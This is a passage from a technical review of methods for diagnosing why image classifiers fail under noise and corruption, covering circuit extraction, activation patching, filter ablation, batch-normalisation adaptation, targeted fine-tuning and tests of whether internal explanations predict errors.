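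Three of the researchers also suspected that the adversarially trained network was more sensitive to changes such as rotation. In a follow-up test with rendered views, its scores varied more than the ordinary network's for three of four objects. Contrary to another expectation, a network trained on pictures with altered textures was no more sensitive to blur than the ordinary one in the scene where a user tried it.

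These follow-up tests could have contradicted the findings, so the findings are more credible than the panda story. The tests provide less evidence about the value of looking inside the network. Sietzen and colleagues report that most of the insights came from watching the predictions, and that finding the neurons a change affects can take a long time.

### Circuits in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so researchers have had to choose other units. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces a sequence of influential neurons through the layers and reports that images of the same category share paths. Other researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. A circuit resembles a datapath, but usually describes a whole class of images instead of a single image.

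Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, select connections rather than neurons. In a vision transformer, each attention head and each block of ordinary neurons adds its output to a running total, which later parts take as input. A connection, or edge, is the contribution of one part to the input of a later one. Their method, Vi-CD, works as follows:

1. Take 128 pictures of a class that the network labels correctly, and make a copy of each with the object painted out.
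2. Run both versions and save the output of every part.
3. For one edge, replace the contribution from the normal picture with the contribution from the painted-out copy.
4. If the class score hardly falls relative to the others, leave the edge replaced. Otherwise, restore it. Continue with the next edge.

The edges that remain form the circuit. In a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10 percent of the edges were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the chosen class. Replacing a contribution with one from another picture has an advantage over AEVis's method of multiplying it by zero, because zeroing many maps at once can put later layers in a state that no real picture would produce.

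But the problem of the two deer-head detectors also occurs here. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class from different sets of pictures, pairs of circuits shared only 60 to 80 percent of their combined edges. They attribute this to redundancy in the network and suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits instead of a single true one.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only the parts that don't depend on the choice of pictures. They delete each example picture with a probability of 0.6, extract a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A part stays if there is strong statistical evidence that more than 95 percent of such circuits would include it. They prove that its place in the circuit would then survive a limited number r of added, removed or swapped pictures, where

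r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With a vote threshold τ of 0.95 and a deletion probability p of 0.6, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change of one picture. In a circuit for digital watches, the neurons that failed the vote mostly responded to things that often appear with a watch, such as hands and wrists.

On the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, the stable circuits of a ResNet-101 scored 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ordinary circuits and 0.57 for the full network. However, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a digital watch circuit that output "digital watch" for every picture would score 1.0. To classify a picture with these circuits, one would already have to know its class to choose the right circuit. The result therefore doesn't show that removing unstable neurons makes a classifier more robust to noise.

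#### A circuit that carries an attack

Żukowska and colleagues went further than AEVis by changing the network to see whether the errors disappeared. They studied attacks on OpenCLIP in which someone adds a misleading word to a picture. They compared pictures with and without the word to extract the circuit that carries its effect. For each part of this circuit, they calculated the average direction in which the word moved the activations. They then subtracted the activations' component in that direction when the network classified a picture. The table gives the results for large text.

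| | Unchanged network | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.1% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 57.0% | 55.8% |

Doing the same with random circuits of equal size did not produce this pattern. This is much better evidence of a cause than the panda case, because the intervention removed most of the errors and had a control. Even after the repair, accuracy on attacked pictures was 7 points below the original accuracy on clean ones. For text placed around the edge of the picture, the repair did more harm, lowering accuracy on clean pictures from 57.1 to 49.9 percent.

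Żukowska and colleagues did not test noise, and they leave the link between circuits and robustness to changed conditions for future work. Errors caused by noise may be harder to isolate than errors caused by a written word. The network has learned to recognise a written word as a distinct object, so the word's effect may well follow a few particular connections, whereas sensor noise damages every patch of the picture at once.

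### Many small changes instead of one missed feature

The explanation of the panda example relies on the assumption that an attack works by disabling or triggering a few recognisable detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different mechanism, based on superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by making each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm on normal pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can exploit all the overlaps together.

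Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "panda ear" direction by 0.1, and an attack changes each feature by 0.05. Each change shifts the ear's apparent strength by only 0.005, but if the attacker chooses the signs so that every change reduces it, the total reduction is 0.5, which could be enough to make the ear detector inactive. An analyst would notice this, as the specialist did, but no single earlier map would be the cause. AEVis looks for the fewest maps that explain an activation, so it would tend to give a short list even if many maps contributed.

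Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which features share neurons, makes networks easier to attack. In small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. There were exceptions, including a dip in vulnerability when features shared neurons in opposite pairs. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, which they estimated indirectly from how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. They know of no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so whether it causes errors there remains open.

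Sparse autoencoders may eventually provide better units of analysis than neurons or feature maps, since they are designed to separate overlapping features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports competitive results from using these features to classify images unlike those in training.

Random noise would cause much less interference through superposition than an attack of the same size. If the same 100 changes had random signs, most would cancel, and the total would typically be about √100 × 0.005 = 0.05, a tenth of the attack's total. Noise must therefore be much stronger to turn off the ear detector through superposition, and at that strength it may also hide the edges and textures that the detector depends on. So a cause found by comparing datapaths under attack may not explain why the same network fails on a grainy photograph.

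## Testing a suspected cause by changing the network or the input

The specialist who used AEVis blamed the panda error on a detector that had missed the boundary between black and white. He could have tested this by replacing the detector's activation with its value on the clean image and checking whether the network then output "panda". Such a test provides evidence about a suspected cause and often takes only one more run of the network.

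### Restoring and inserting activations

Activation patching overwrites part of one run with numbers saved from another. It works in both directions:

- **Restoring:** run the noisy picture, but give the suspected activation its clean value. The later layers then compute with that value.
- **Inserting:** run the clean picture, but give the suspected activation its noisy value.

In the two-neuron network from the attribution section, noise lowered the margin from 1.6 to −0.9. Patching one hidden neuron at a time gives these margins:

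| Change | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Restore h₂ to 0 in the noisy run | 0.9 | Right |
| Restore h₁ to 1.6 in the noisy run | −0.2 | Wrong |
| Insert the noisy h₂ in the clean run | −0.2 | Wrong |
| Insert the noisy h₁ in the clean run | 0.9 | Right |

The change in h₂ was necessary for the error, because the label is right without it even though h₁ is still damaged. It was also sufficient, because it makes the label wrong by itself. The change in h₁ was neither. (The numbers repeat because, with only two neurons, restoring one is the same as inserting the other. In a larger network, these are separate tests.)

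*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to the method for language models, swaps "necessary" and "sufficient" because it applies them to the correct behaviour rather than the wrong prediction. In the guide, restoring shows which activations are sufficient to bring the correct behaviour back, and inserting shows which are necessary to keep it. The two uses are consistent, because if a clean value is sufficient to restore the right label, the damage to that value was necessary for the wrong label.

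The two tests can have four outcomes:

| Does restoring correct the label? | Does inserting make it wrong? | What this shows about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Necessary and sufficient |
| Yes | No | Necessary, but only harmful together with other damage |
| No | Yes | Sufficient, but other damage is enough without it |
| No | No | Neither, although it may still lower the margin |

If noise disables two detectors and losing either one is enough to change the label, restoring only one of them won't correct the label. An analyst who only restores activations one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither loss caused the error, so it's worth restoring suspected detectors in pairs as well.

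A label either changes or doesn't, but the margin shows partial effects:

recovery = (patched margin − noisy margin) / (clean margin − noisy margin)

Restoring h₂ recovers 1.8/2.5, or 72 percent, of the lost margin, and restoring h₁ recovers 28 percent. The shares add up to 100 percent only because the margin is a weighted sum of the two neurons. In earlier layers, they can add up to more or less than 100 percent, and some can be negative.

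*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applies this formula to vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment restored one attention operation or one group of ordinary neurons at a time, using 100 images for each of 15 corruptions at severity 5. In one of the models, InternVL3-2B, many blocks in the middle of the image encoder each accounted for a little of the damage, and no single part accounted for much. Restoring an early part made the answers worse under low-frequency corruptions, perhaps because the parts around it were still processing corrupted input.

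A high recovery score in this experiment doesn't guarantee a right answer. The margin compares the right option with the average of the wrong ones, so one wrong option may still score higher than the right one. The recovery formula also becomes unreliable when a corruption hardly lowers the margin, as with changes in brightness, because it then divides by a small number.

The experiment also restored the entire output of individual blocks, which brought back the clean margin exactly. This is a good check that the code works, but it cannot locate the damage, because the result must be clean whenever the later layers receive only clean values, whichever block is restored. Patching is informative only when it restores part of a layer's output.

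To explain a noise error by patching, the second picture has to be the same scene with the noise under study. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) avoids Gaussian noise and instead pairs pictures of different things, such as a puppy and a goat, so patching between them shows which parts of a network distinguish puppies from goats.

### Switching off suspected filters

Patching needs a clean copy of the picture, which usually doesn't exist for a photograph from a real camera. An analyst can instead switch a filter off, by setting its output to zero, and see whether the prediction improves. In the two-neuron network, switching off h₂ has the same effect as restoring its clean value, because that value was zero. Usually the effects differ, since a filter disturbed by noise may still carry information that helps the network classify the picture.

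A large network has thousands of filters, so the analyst needs a way to choose which ones to test. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) ranks filters by parameter-space saliency. The method starts from the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability.

1. For one picture, compute how fast the loss changes with each weight, and ignore the sign.
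2. Average these rates over the weights of each filter to get its score, s.
3. Standardise the score: (s − average of s over many pictures) / standard deviation of s over those pictures.

Filters near the input score high on almost every picture, so they would top every list without the last step. Because of that step, the list contains filters that are unusually sensitive on this picture.

Levin and colleagues tested the ranking on all the ImageNet validation images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Switching off the 100 top-ranked filters reduced the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30 percent, compared with about 7 percent for 100 random filters. Switching off the lowest-ranked filters had no effect. Confidence in the right class was highest with about 20 top-ranked filters off. Switching off about 30, or roughly 0.1 percent of the network's filters, corrected 12 percent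 of the errors, and switching off more corrected fewer.

The corrected labels are better evidence than the drop in confidence. Confidence also fell when Levin and colleagues switched off top-ranked filters for pictures that the network had classified correctly, so the drop may mean only that the network has lost filters it relies on. Still, 88 percent of the errors remained, and some of the corrected ones may have been close calls that any disturbance would have changed, since switching off random or even low-ranked filters also corrected some errors.

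The ranking also ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether a filter should respond more or less. Because it requires the true label, it can help diagnose known errors but can't correct new ones.

#### One picture as a lesson for others

If a few filters cause a whole family of errors, correcting them for one picture should help with the others. Levin and colleagues tested this by giving the network one small training step on a single misclassified picture, changing at most 1 percent of the network's filters. They then looked at the ten misclassified pictures with the most similar filter scores in ImageNet-V2, a separately collected test set. These similar pictures mostly involve the same two classes. For example, when the first picture was a Great Pyrenees labelled "kuvasz" (another large white dog), the similar ones were either Great Pyrenees labelled "kuvasz" or kuvasz labelled "Great Pyrenees".

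Updating the 150 top-ranked filters corrected as many of the training pictures as updating the whole network did. It also corrected clearly more of the neighbours than updating random or low-ranked filters did. The researchers scaled the steps to equal size, so the advantage didn't come from changing the top-ranked filters more.

This supports the idea that similar errors involve the same filters. But all the neighbours were already misclassified, so the test could measure only corrections, not new mistakes. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their targeted training introduced new errors.

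#### Whether this carries over to noise

These were ordinary ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, on pictures without added noise. A separate test is needed to show whether the method finds the filters behind noise errors. One could take pictures that the network labels correctly when clean and incorrectly when noisy, rank the filters on the noisy copies, and switch off the top ones. The scores should be standardised against noisy pictures that the network still labels correctly, because with clean pictures as the baseline, every noisy picture would probably flag the filters that respond to noise in general, whether or not they affect the label.

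### Removing one disturbance from the picture

The same logic works on the input. In the two-neuron network, restoring pixel x₂ to its clean value of 0.4 gives a margin of 1.4, and restoring x₁ to 1.0 gives −0.5. The error therefore required the change in x₂ but not the change in x₁, although the relevance of both pixels had changed a great deal.

Levin and colleagues ran a similar test on a picture of a great white shark that the network labelled "killer whale". The picture also showed a seal and a boat. Covering the seal, the obvious suspect, didn't change the label, but covering the areas that most affected the ten top-ranked filters did. Those areas included parts of both the seal and the boat. They then pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark pictures, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75 percent on average. So adding the pair makes the wrong class more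 likely, but usually only slightly.

In a larger test, they covered the most suspicious areas outside the main object, which raised the average score of the right class. As a control, they covered the same number of random pixels outside the object, which made no significant difference.

Pictures may have several disturbances at once, such as darkness, blur and fog. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, studied this in vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. They define the contribution of a disturbance as

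contribution = failure risk with all the disturbances − failure risk without this one

In episodes where the model OpenVLA faced both altered lighting and an altered camera angle, correcting the lighting alone would lower the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, and correcting the angle alone by 0.19. Correcting both would lower it by 0.86, close to the measured reduction of 0.85. Either disturbance alone was nearly enough to make the robot fail, so removing one at a time made both look almost harmless.

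A visible disturbance can also have little effect. On a real robot, removing near-darkness lowered the failure rate by 0.96, but removing a stray object lowered it by only 0.04. A general vision-language model that rated the same disturbances from the images gave the stray object a rating of 0.35.

Sobolewski and colleagues had to estimate these risks because repeating a robot's task is slow and can damage the robot. With an image classifier and artificial corruptions, an analyst can run every combination. Real photographs are harder to test because software that removes noise also removes some fine detail. If the label improves after denoising, the noise was probably involved, but if it doesn't, the lost detail may be the reason. A second photograph of the same scene in better light gives a cleaner comparison.

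### Repairs that point to a location

Researchers can repair part of a network and measure how much accuracy recovers across many corrupted pictures, rather than testing one picture at a time. If the repair restores accuracy, that part is a suspected cause of the wrong predictions.

#### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a step that puts each feature map on a standard scale:

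normalised activation = (activation − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the map's activations, which the network stores during training. They may not fit noisy pictures. Suppose a map has a stored average of 2 and standard deviation of 1, but its activations on noisy pictures have an average of 5 and standard deviation of 2. An activation of 7 is only one standard deviation above the average for noisy pictures, but the network turns it into (7 − 2)/1 = 5, an extreme value.

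Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed μ and σ on unlabelled corrupted images without changing the learned weights. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy rose from 39.2 to 50.7 percent. The mCE of all 25 networks in a standard software library improved, typically by about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), a concurrent paper, reports a similar benefit.

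A few pictures are enough if the new statistics are blended with the old ones:

μ = (N × stored average + n × new average) / (N + n)

where n is the number of new pictures and N sets how much the stored average counts. The variance σ² follows the same formula. With N = 16, adapting to a single corrupted picture lowered the mCE to 71.4.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that corrupted pictures still contain the features the network relies on, which is convincing because rescaling could not have restored lost information. They also suggest that shifts in the averages and spreads explain most of the lost accuracy. This is harder to accept, because rescaling recovered less than a third of the loss. Corruption lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 percent on clean pictures to 39.2 percent, a drop of 36.9 points, and rescaling recovered 11.5 of them.

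The repair also doesn't show that batch normalisation is the cause. Versions of ResNet-50 trained without it had an mCE of about 72, better than the unrepaired network but much worse than the repaired one. Schneider and colleagues think the same shift happens in those networks, but in a form that is harder to correct. They found the largest shifts in certain early and late layers, but they recomputed the statistics throughout the network, so the repair doesn't show which layers mattered.

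The benefit depends on the pictures sharing a corruption. When the researchers mixed all the corruptions and severities together, the error rate only fell from 61.1 to 60.9 percent. The method therefore suits a camera with steady noise better than a mixed stream of pictures. It also had little or no benefit for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. One network's mCE went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger one's got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Most vision transformers have no stored statistics to correct, because they use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for every input.

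#### Retraining only the first layers

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of a network at a time on a small set of labelled corrupted pictures and kept the other blocks frozen. They used 1,000 pictures per corruption for CIFAR-10-C (the corrupted version of CIFAR-10) and 5,000 for ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy on other pictures with the same corruption at severity 5, averaged over corruptions.

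| Layers retrained | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 18.2% |
| All | 79.9% | 50.7% |
| Best single block | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The best part of the network to retrain depends on the kind of change. For both datasets of corrupted pictures, it was the first block, near the input. It was the last layer when the researchers kept the pictures the same but swapped the labels, and a middle block when the classes contained new subtypes, such as different vegetables.

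Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a corruption multiplies every picture x by the same invertible matrix A, and the first layer has weights B. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels the corruption, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only the last layer may not work, because the first ReLU may already have discarded information that the last layer needs. This argument covers some kinds of blur but not random noise, because no fixed matrix can undo noise that is different in every picture. The experiments included several kinds of noise, but the theorem doesn't explain those results.

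The advantage over retraining everything is also modest, at 2.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.9 on ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-10-C it shrank with more training pictures. It was much larger when the network had to adapt continuously without labels. On ImageNet-C, updating all the layers in this way reduced accuracy from 46.5 to 1.8 percent, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0 percent.

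Later work supports the focus on early layers. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that shallow layers become robust to corruption early in training and then lose this property. It proposes stabilising those layers early on and reverting some weights. This fits with the stable-filter method of Yang and colleagues, which worked best in the first layer. But *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that the ResNet-18 layer with the most useful features for a corruption on CIFAR-10-C was often not the best one for the same corruption on CIFAR-100-C. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a layer identified on one dataset is the right one for another.

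#### Aligning attention maps

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, suspected a different cause and used class activation maps, an earlier form of Grad-CAM. Each map is the sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, each multiplied by its weight in the class's logit. On corrupted pictures, the class activation maps often moved away from the object or broke into pieces, and these changes were associated with lower accuracy.

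The AR2 method keeps a frozen copy of the original network. It trains the convolutional layers so that the maps of both the clean and the corrupted picture match the frozen copy's maps of the clean picture. It alternates this with ordinary training on labelled clean and corrupted pictures. The table shows the mCE.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.2 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary training only | 82.0 | 69.2 |
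| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 |

On ImageNet-C, AR2 reached an mCE of 54.0, compared with 64.1 for AugMix, but AugMix was better on Gaussian noise (62.0 against 64.2) and shot noise (61.0 against 64.9). AR2 also had an advantage in this comparison because it trains a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions on examples of that corruption, whereas AugMix is a single network that wasn't trained on any of them. Zhang, Wang and Zhao plan a version that handles all the corruptions with one network.

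This doesn't establish that misplaced attention caused the errors. In the ResNets tested, averaging a class's map over all positions gives that class's logit, apart from a constant. A network that learns to match the maps therefore also learns to match the clean logits, wherever in the picture the evidence lies. Testing a version of AR2 that matched only the logits would show whether the positions matter. The "ordinary training only" row doesn't test this because it leaves out the matching altogether.

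That row may also be a weak comparison. Lee and colleagues gained 27 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by retraining a whole network on only 1,000 corrupted pictures per corruption. The networks and severities differed, but the small gain from ordinary training here suggests that more or better-tuned training might have closed some of the gap.

### Why a repair can work without removing the cause

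One reason is compensation, where a change in one part of the network makes up for a fault in another. Lee and colleagues showed this in an experiment where they knew the location of the fault, because they had created it by adding random noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 network. They then retrained one block at a time on clean pictures. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

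| Block retrained | Fault in block 1 | Fault in block 2 | Fault in block 3 | Fault in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |

In the first three columns, retraining the faulty block clearly worked best, so a repair can be a good guide to where the fault is. But when the fault was in the last layer, retraining block 3 worked just as well, because block 3 learned to produce features that the damaged layer could use. Someone who tried retraining only block 3 would have wrongly concluded that the fault was there.

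With noisy pictures, it is even less clear where in the network the errors originate. No block has a fault in this sense, since the weights are the same as when the network classified the clean pictures correctly. If retraining the first block fixes the errors, that shows the network can compensate for the corruption there, but not that the first block caused them.

Another reason is that interventions can create activations that no picture would produce. Restoring h₁ in the two-neuron network gives h₁ = 1.6 and h₂ = 0.9. To produce both, the pixels would need values of about 1.37 and 1.13, but pixel values can't exceed 1. The margin of −0.2 is still correct arithmetic, but no picture could put the network in that state. In a deep network, the later layers have never trained on such combinations and may respond to them unpredictably, so an error that appears after patching may come from the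 patch itself.

Switching off many filters has the same problem. It helps to try gentler changes too, such as moving an activation only part of the way to its clean value. Levin and colleagues saw similar trends when they added slight random noise to the weights of the top-ranked filters instead of switching the filters off.

### Controls for causal claims

A repair is convincing only if the same repair made elsewhere in the network helps less. Pasichnyk (2026) gives a candid example from an earlier version of *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*. Pasichnyk divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers, computed the gradient of the loss on the CIFAR-10 images that the network misclassified, and retrained the three groups with the largest gradients. This corrected 55 errors and introduced 49. In that version, Pasichnyk presented the net gain of six as evidence that gradients show which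 layers to repair.

Pasichnyk later retrained all 35 possible sets of three groups on a similar network with 453 errors. The suspected set ranked 11th with a net gain of 7, while the best set gained 18 and the worst lost 20. A set chosen at random would do at least as well as the suspected one 31 percent of the time. The same three groups had also been diagnosed in a network trained by a different method, so a diagnosis can be reproducible and still be little help in choosing a repair.

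Still, sets that included the group with the largest gradient gained 6.2 on average, while the others lost 1.4. The worst sets consisted mostly of groups with small gradients. Lee and colleagues had more success with a related measure, the length of the gradient divided by the length of the weights, which was highest for the faulty block in their planted-fault experiment. A large fault in one block is probably easier to locate than the scattered errors of a network that is already 95 percent accurate. Errors caused by image noise could resemble either case.

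An analyst should therefore ask for several comparisons before accepting a causal claim:

- **Random components.** Change the same number of randomly chosen filters or layers by the same amount, and repeat this many times. Zhang and colleagues did this when they removed unstable concepts.
- **The least suspicious components.** If changing these helps just as much, the ranking contains no useful information.
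- **Pictures not used to find the suspect.** These should include new draws of the noise, since a repair might fit one particular pattern of specks.
- **Other kinds of noise.** A repair that works on only one kind may have taught the network to recognise that kind.
- **Clean pictures.** Count new errors as well as corrected ones, because a total can hide both.

AR2 shows why it is useful to test a repair on other corruptions. Zhang, Wang and Zhao tested each repaired network on the 14 corruptions it hadn't trained on, which gives 210 combinations. Only 7 of these got worse on CIFAR-10-C, while 72 did on ImageNet-C, although by less than one point of corruption error on average. This suggests that the repairs corrected something many corruptions have in common more often on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, training on blur barely helped with noise, so that repair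 seems to have been specific to blur.

Accuracy on clean pictures changed little in both studies. Gao and colleagues saw little or no change in their transformers, and AR2's ImageNet networks had clean errors of 23.8 to 24.5 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for the original. If clean accuracy falls sharply after a repair, the network may have learned a different way of classifying pictures. Its better results on noisy pictures would then be weak evidence of why the original failed.

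## Whether internal explanations predict robustness failures

Restoring activations or switching off filters can explain an error that has already happened. Someone who knows why a classifier fails under noise should also be able to forecast errors that nobody has seen yet. When researchers write that an explanation "predicts failures", they may mean any of four forecasts:

| Question | What the analyst forecasts | Simple method to beat |
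|---|---|---|
| Which conditions? | The error rate for each kind and severity of noise | The share of predictions that noise changes |
| Which pictures? | Whether the classifier will mislabel this picture | Softmax confidence |
| Which networks? | The order of several networks under noise | Accuracy on clean pictures |
| What will people foresee? | Whether a person who sees the explanation guesses the classifier's label | The same guess without the explanation |

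A good answer to one question can be useless for another. For example, an operator who knows that a certain blur causes a 40 percent error rate still doesn't know which pictures to check.

### What a fair test needs

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They repeat an older criticism that heatmaps often build intuition without yielding a testable claim.

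An analyst should write down the forecast before seeing which labels were wrong. The test should also include kinds of noise that weren't used to make the forecast. Lee and colleagues explain why with a translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors, so a neuron that responds to "doctor" can't be told apart from one that responds to "male". Similarly, if every grainy picture in a study is also dark, a neuron that seems to signal noise may only signal darkness. Finally, the forecast should do better than a simple method that doesn't use internal explanations.

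A forecast about a single picture is usually a warning score. The standard measure of such a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified picture has a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three misclassified pictures have warning scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correctly classified ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The misclassified picture has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

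A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if errors are rare. If a classifier gets 10 of 1,000 pictures wrong, a threshold that flags 80 percent of the misclassified pictures and 10 percent of the correctly classified ones will flag 8 errors and 99 correct predictions, so more than nine in ten warnings are false.

Mixing noise severities can also inflate the AUROC. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 mildly noisy pictures and 90 of 100 very noisy ones. A score based only on whether the noise is mild or strong has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 200 pictures, although it is no better than guessing within either group. A study of individual pictures should therefore report the AUROC for each condition separately.

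### Which conditions will cause errors

Sabour and colleagues tested whether representation drift is larger for the corruptions that cause more errors. They ran a frozen vision transformer on clean images and on copies that each had one of 15 corruptions at one of five severities, for 75 conditions in total. Each condition had 10,000 images for CIFAR-100-C and 50,000 for ImageNet-C. For each condition, they averaged the relative drift over images and layers, using the mean activations of the patches.

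The correlation between drift and error rate was 0.73 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.78 on ImageNet-C (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). But almost anything that grows with severity would correlate with the error rate, including the severity number itself. To remove this effect, Sabour and colleagues subtracted the average drift and error rate at each severity from the individual values. For example, if severity 5 has an average drift of 0.6 and an average error rate of 60 percent, a blur at that severity with a drift of 0.7 and an error rate of 65 percent counts as +0.1 and +5 percentage points. The remaining correlation shows whether corruptions with unusually large drift for their severity also cause unusually many errors.

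| | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all 75 conditions | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with severity held fixed | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 95% interval for the second row | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.77 |

The intervals are wide because the calculation rests on 15 corruptions instead of 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Sabour and colleagues resampled whole corruptions because the five severities of one corruption are not independent evidence. The relation is probably real, but drift accounts for only about 40 percent of the remaining variation in error on CIFAR-100-C and 28 percent on ImageNet-C (the squares of 0.63 and 0.53).

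Drift is hard to use as a forecast because measuring it requires a clean copy of every noisy picture, which a deployed camera doesn't supply. If an analyst has labeled clean pictures and adds the noise artificially, counting the errors directly is easier. Drift could be useful when the clean pictures have no labels, but the analyst could instead measure the share of predictions that change, which requires the same two runs and no access to the layers. The correlations alone don't show that drift would predict failures better than this share.

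Two other measurements by Sabour and colleagues need only one picture. One compares the average step between successive layers with the direct distance from the first layer to the last:

magnitude = average step length / distance from start to end

If the activations move 3 units and then 4 units in the same direction, the average step is 3.5, the direct distance is 7, and the magnitude is 3.5/7 = 0.5. If the second step is at right angles to the first, the direct distance is 5 and the magnitude is 0.7. The other measurement does the same with angles. As the corruption became more severe, the values for corrupted pictures moved further from those for clean ones, so the measurements might work as a noise alarm in a deployed system. An error alarm would also have to separate the noisy pictures that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

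Sabour and colleagues also tried to reduce the drift. They added small trainable parts to the frozen network and trained them to bring the activations of corrupted pictures closer to those of the clean versions. To test each corruption, they trained on the other 14. With a further adjustment during use, average accuracy at severity 5 of CIFAR-100-C rose from 61.6 to 78.2 percent. This fits the idea that drift contributes to the errors, but the training also matched the class scores directly, so the smaller drift may not explain the whole gain. In a version trained without clean pictures, accuracy on impulse noise fell from 54.1 to 45.3 percent.

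Zhang and colleagues come closer to a real forecast. They selected concepts that were stable under some corruptions, and these concepts also helped under a corruption not used in the selection.

### Which pictures the classifier will mislabel

The obvious warning score for a single picture is low softmax confidence, meaning a low probability for the predicted class. It requires almost no extra computation and no noise-free copy of the picture. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right, and it ranks pictures well if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Halving every confidence value would ruin the calibration but wouldn't change the ranking, or the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

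Calibration depends heavily on the corruption. Sabour and colleagues measured it by grouping pictures by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. For their unmodified transformer at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the average gap was 2.7 percentage points under motion blur but 48.1 under fog. The network classified 65.7 percent of the foggy pictures correctly, so overconfidence could explain at most 34.3 points of the gap, and its confidence must also have been far too low on many pictures it got right. Sending every prediction below 50 percent confidence to a human checker would therefore give very different results in fog and in motion blur.

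#### Drift and confidence in satellite pictures

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared drift with confidence image by image. They used 16 frozen encoders: eight trained on satellite or aerial images, seven trained on ordinary photographs, and a simple baseline with random filters, which they left out of the drift analysis. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder using clean images from four satellite and aerial datasets, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise (shot noise combined with Gaussian noise) or motion blur at five severities.

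Confidence hardly responded to drift, the distance between a picture's clean and corrupted activations in the last layer of the encoder. The rank correlation between the two was only about −0.17 for the encoders trained on photographs and −0.07 for those trained on satellite pictures. If confidence were a good sign of internal damage, it would fall more consistently as drift grew.

Lehmann and colleagues also counted the pictures that had above-median drift and were misclassified with more than 90 percent confidence. These made up 14 percent of all test pictures for the satellite encoders and 6 percent for the others. They are the most dangerous errors for a system that relies on confidence. But the count doesn't show that measuring drift would have caught them, because correctly classified pictures can also have large drift. Comparing the AUROC of drift with that of confidence within each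 condition would test this.

#### Leaving out the least confident predictions

If confidence ranks pictures well, accuracy should improve when the system leaves its least confident predictions to a person. Lehmann and colleagues removed the least confident 10 percent and found that the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as severity rose, and became slightly negative for a few encoders. They conclude that confidence can't be used to avoid these errors.

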